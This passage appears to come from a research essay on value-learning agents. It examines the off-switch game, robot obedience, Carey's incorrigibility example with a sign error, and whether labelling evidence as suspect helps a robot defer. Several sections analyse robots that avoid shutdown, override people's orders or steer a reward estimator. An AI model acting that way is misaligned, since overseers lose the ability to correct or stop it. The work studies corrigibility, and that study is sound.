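The rule matters because it prevents a learner from gaining by steering its own conclusions. A commenter on the online essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* describes a system with two parts. An estimator infers rewards from behaviour by a fixed method, and an actor tries to maximise reward according to the estimator's final estimate. The actor does best by biasing the estimator towards rewards that are easy to satisfy, for example by giving people heroin so that they ask for more. The commenter argues that a single Bayesian agent that maximises expected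 reward under its prior would have no such incentive.

A cut learner could resemble the two-part system if it scores its plans by the cut belief it expects to hold at the end. The designer can remove the incentive to steer by having the learner score plans by its current belief instead, but the learner in the menu example would still prefer not to look.

### Why a learner would defer

Good's theorem also underlies an argument that value learners will let people switch them off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. If the person vetoes exactly the plans that would harm them, the robot never expects to lose by deferring, and it expects to gain if it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

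Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. A robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

The argument works only if Alice's answer carries information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot treats the answer as random, deferring is never better than its best alternative. In the hotel example, asking would be worth only 0.6 × 10, or 6. A badly placed cut could have the same effect. If the designer labels Alice's answers as suspect evidence about her values, and the robot judges each outcome by the cut belief it will hold after she answers, neither approval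 nor a veto will change how it values the hotel. The robot would then book without asking. This is also an inference, but it suggests that a cut should never label instructions to stop as suspect.

### Missing features and a wrong β

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do what it thinks the person would really prefer. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot's model is correct, a robot that infers their preferences does better than one that always obeys. The paper then tests what happens when the model is wrong.

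A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so it doesn't change how a robot acts if the robot uses the best-fitting reward function and has no prior. A robot that uses the posterior mean may act differently, because β determines how much weight orders get relative to the prior.

Leaving out a feature the person cares about is more harmful than adding an irrelevant one. Suppose a robot rates three hotels on quietness and comfort, and the scores are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of the two features makes the middle hotel the single best choice. If Alice orders the robot to book that hotel because it accepts dogs, and the robot's model has no feature for dogs, the robot will override her. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than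 they would have with the correct model, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

None of these papers considers a cut, so we have to infer from their examples whether one would have helped. A cut that protects β cannot restore obedience in the robot with no prior, since β doesn't affect its actions. It could help a robot that has a prior and estimates β, by keeping Alice's puzzling orders from lowering that estimate, but the robot still couldn't represent her reason for wanting the middle hotel.

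Milli and colleagues propose a more direct check. The robot obeys its first ten orders and tests whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with the right features and no prior would almost always have done so. If the robot often would not have, it obeys every later order too. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

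### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such checks depend on too much of the system working correctly. Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. The person seems to it to choose the same action every time, so it predicts the choice perfectly, passes the check, and then does harm.

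His main example involves a programmer's mistake. A safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot value the risky plan at 2 or 54 instead. A robot with this error always takes the risky plan. This loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the robot could ever gain.

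Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects to do better by continuing. If the programmer hard-codes obedience to the instruction, the person can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it does anything else. The average result is then 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the instruction works, it will. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down works if avoiding shutdown would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding shutdown would leave it slightly better off.

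*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says the two papers disagree about whether this behaviour of value learners is a "feature" or a "bug". Carey points out that the earlier guarantees assume a correct posterior. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative value learner will obey shutdown requests under four conditions, one of which is that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown.

A cut would not have prevented the failure in Carey's main example, because a cut changes only beliefs and the faulty robot prefers the risky plan whatever it believes about the person. A cut could limit the harm from a sign error that affected only the code for interpreting clicks, provided that it kept clicks from affecting the reward function. Carey recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. This also isolates a component from faults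 elsewhere, but it controls what the robot does instead of what it believes.

### Misleading answers and overconfidence

Neth shows that a robot may refuse to defer even without a programming error. Suppose the robot thinks the hotel's value to Alice is between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always accurate. If each answer has a probability ε of being misleading, perhaps because the robot misheard or Alice is deceiving herself, asking is worth

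40.5 − 41ε

Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, the robot expects to do better by booking without asking than by asking and being bound by the answer. Good's theorem still holds, because it applies to hearing an answer without being bound by it. At ε = 2%, the robot would lose nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel even if she said no.

Whether a cut would help depends on why the robot is so confident. Suppose its trusted evidence supports only the earlier range of −40 to 60, and it arrived at −10 to 90 by misreading Alice's clicks on pictures of luxury hotels. A cut would return it to the earlier range, where asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so it would defer if fewer than 31% of her answers were misleading. This calculation, which is not in Neth's paper, is probably the best case for using a cut to make a robot defer. It fits the finding in *The AI off-switch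 problem as a signalling game* (2025) that, when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

If the clicks were sound, the cut would make the robot ask when it shouldn't. At ε = 10%, Alice would lose about 3.6 points on average if the robot asked. If the trusted evidence had caused the overconfidence, the cut would preserve it.

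A learner's uncertainty may not last in any case. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an argument from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, that a learner with the wrong rule for inferring values could resist being switched off, learn everything it can from people, and then pursue its mistaken conclusion. Russell maintains that the learner would still let people switch it off. A cut can stop suspect data from making a learner overconfident, but the learner's uncertainty will still shrink as trusted data accumulate. With 10,000 considered choices in the food example, the standard deviation would be 0.01. If those choices were idealised, the learner would be almost certain of the wrong preference and would have little reason to ask questions.
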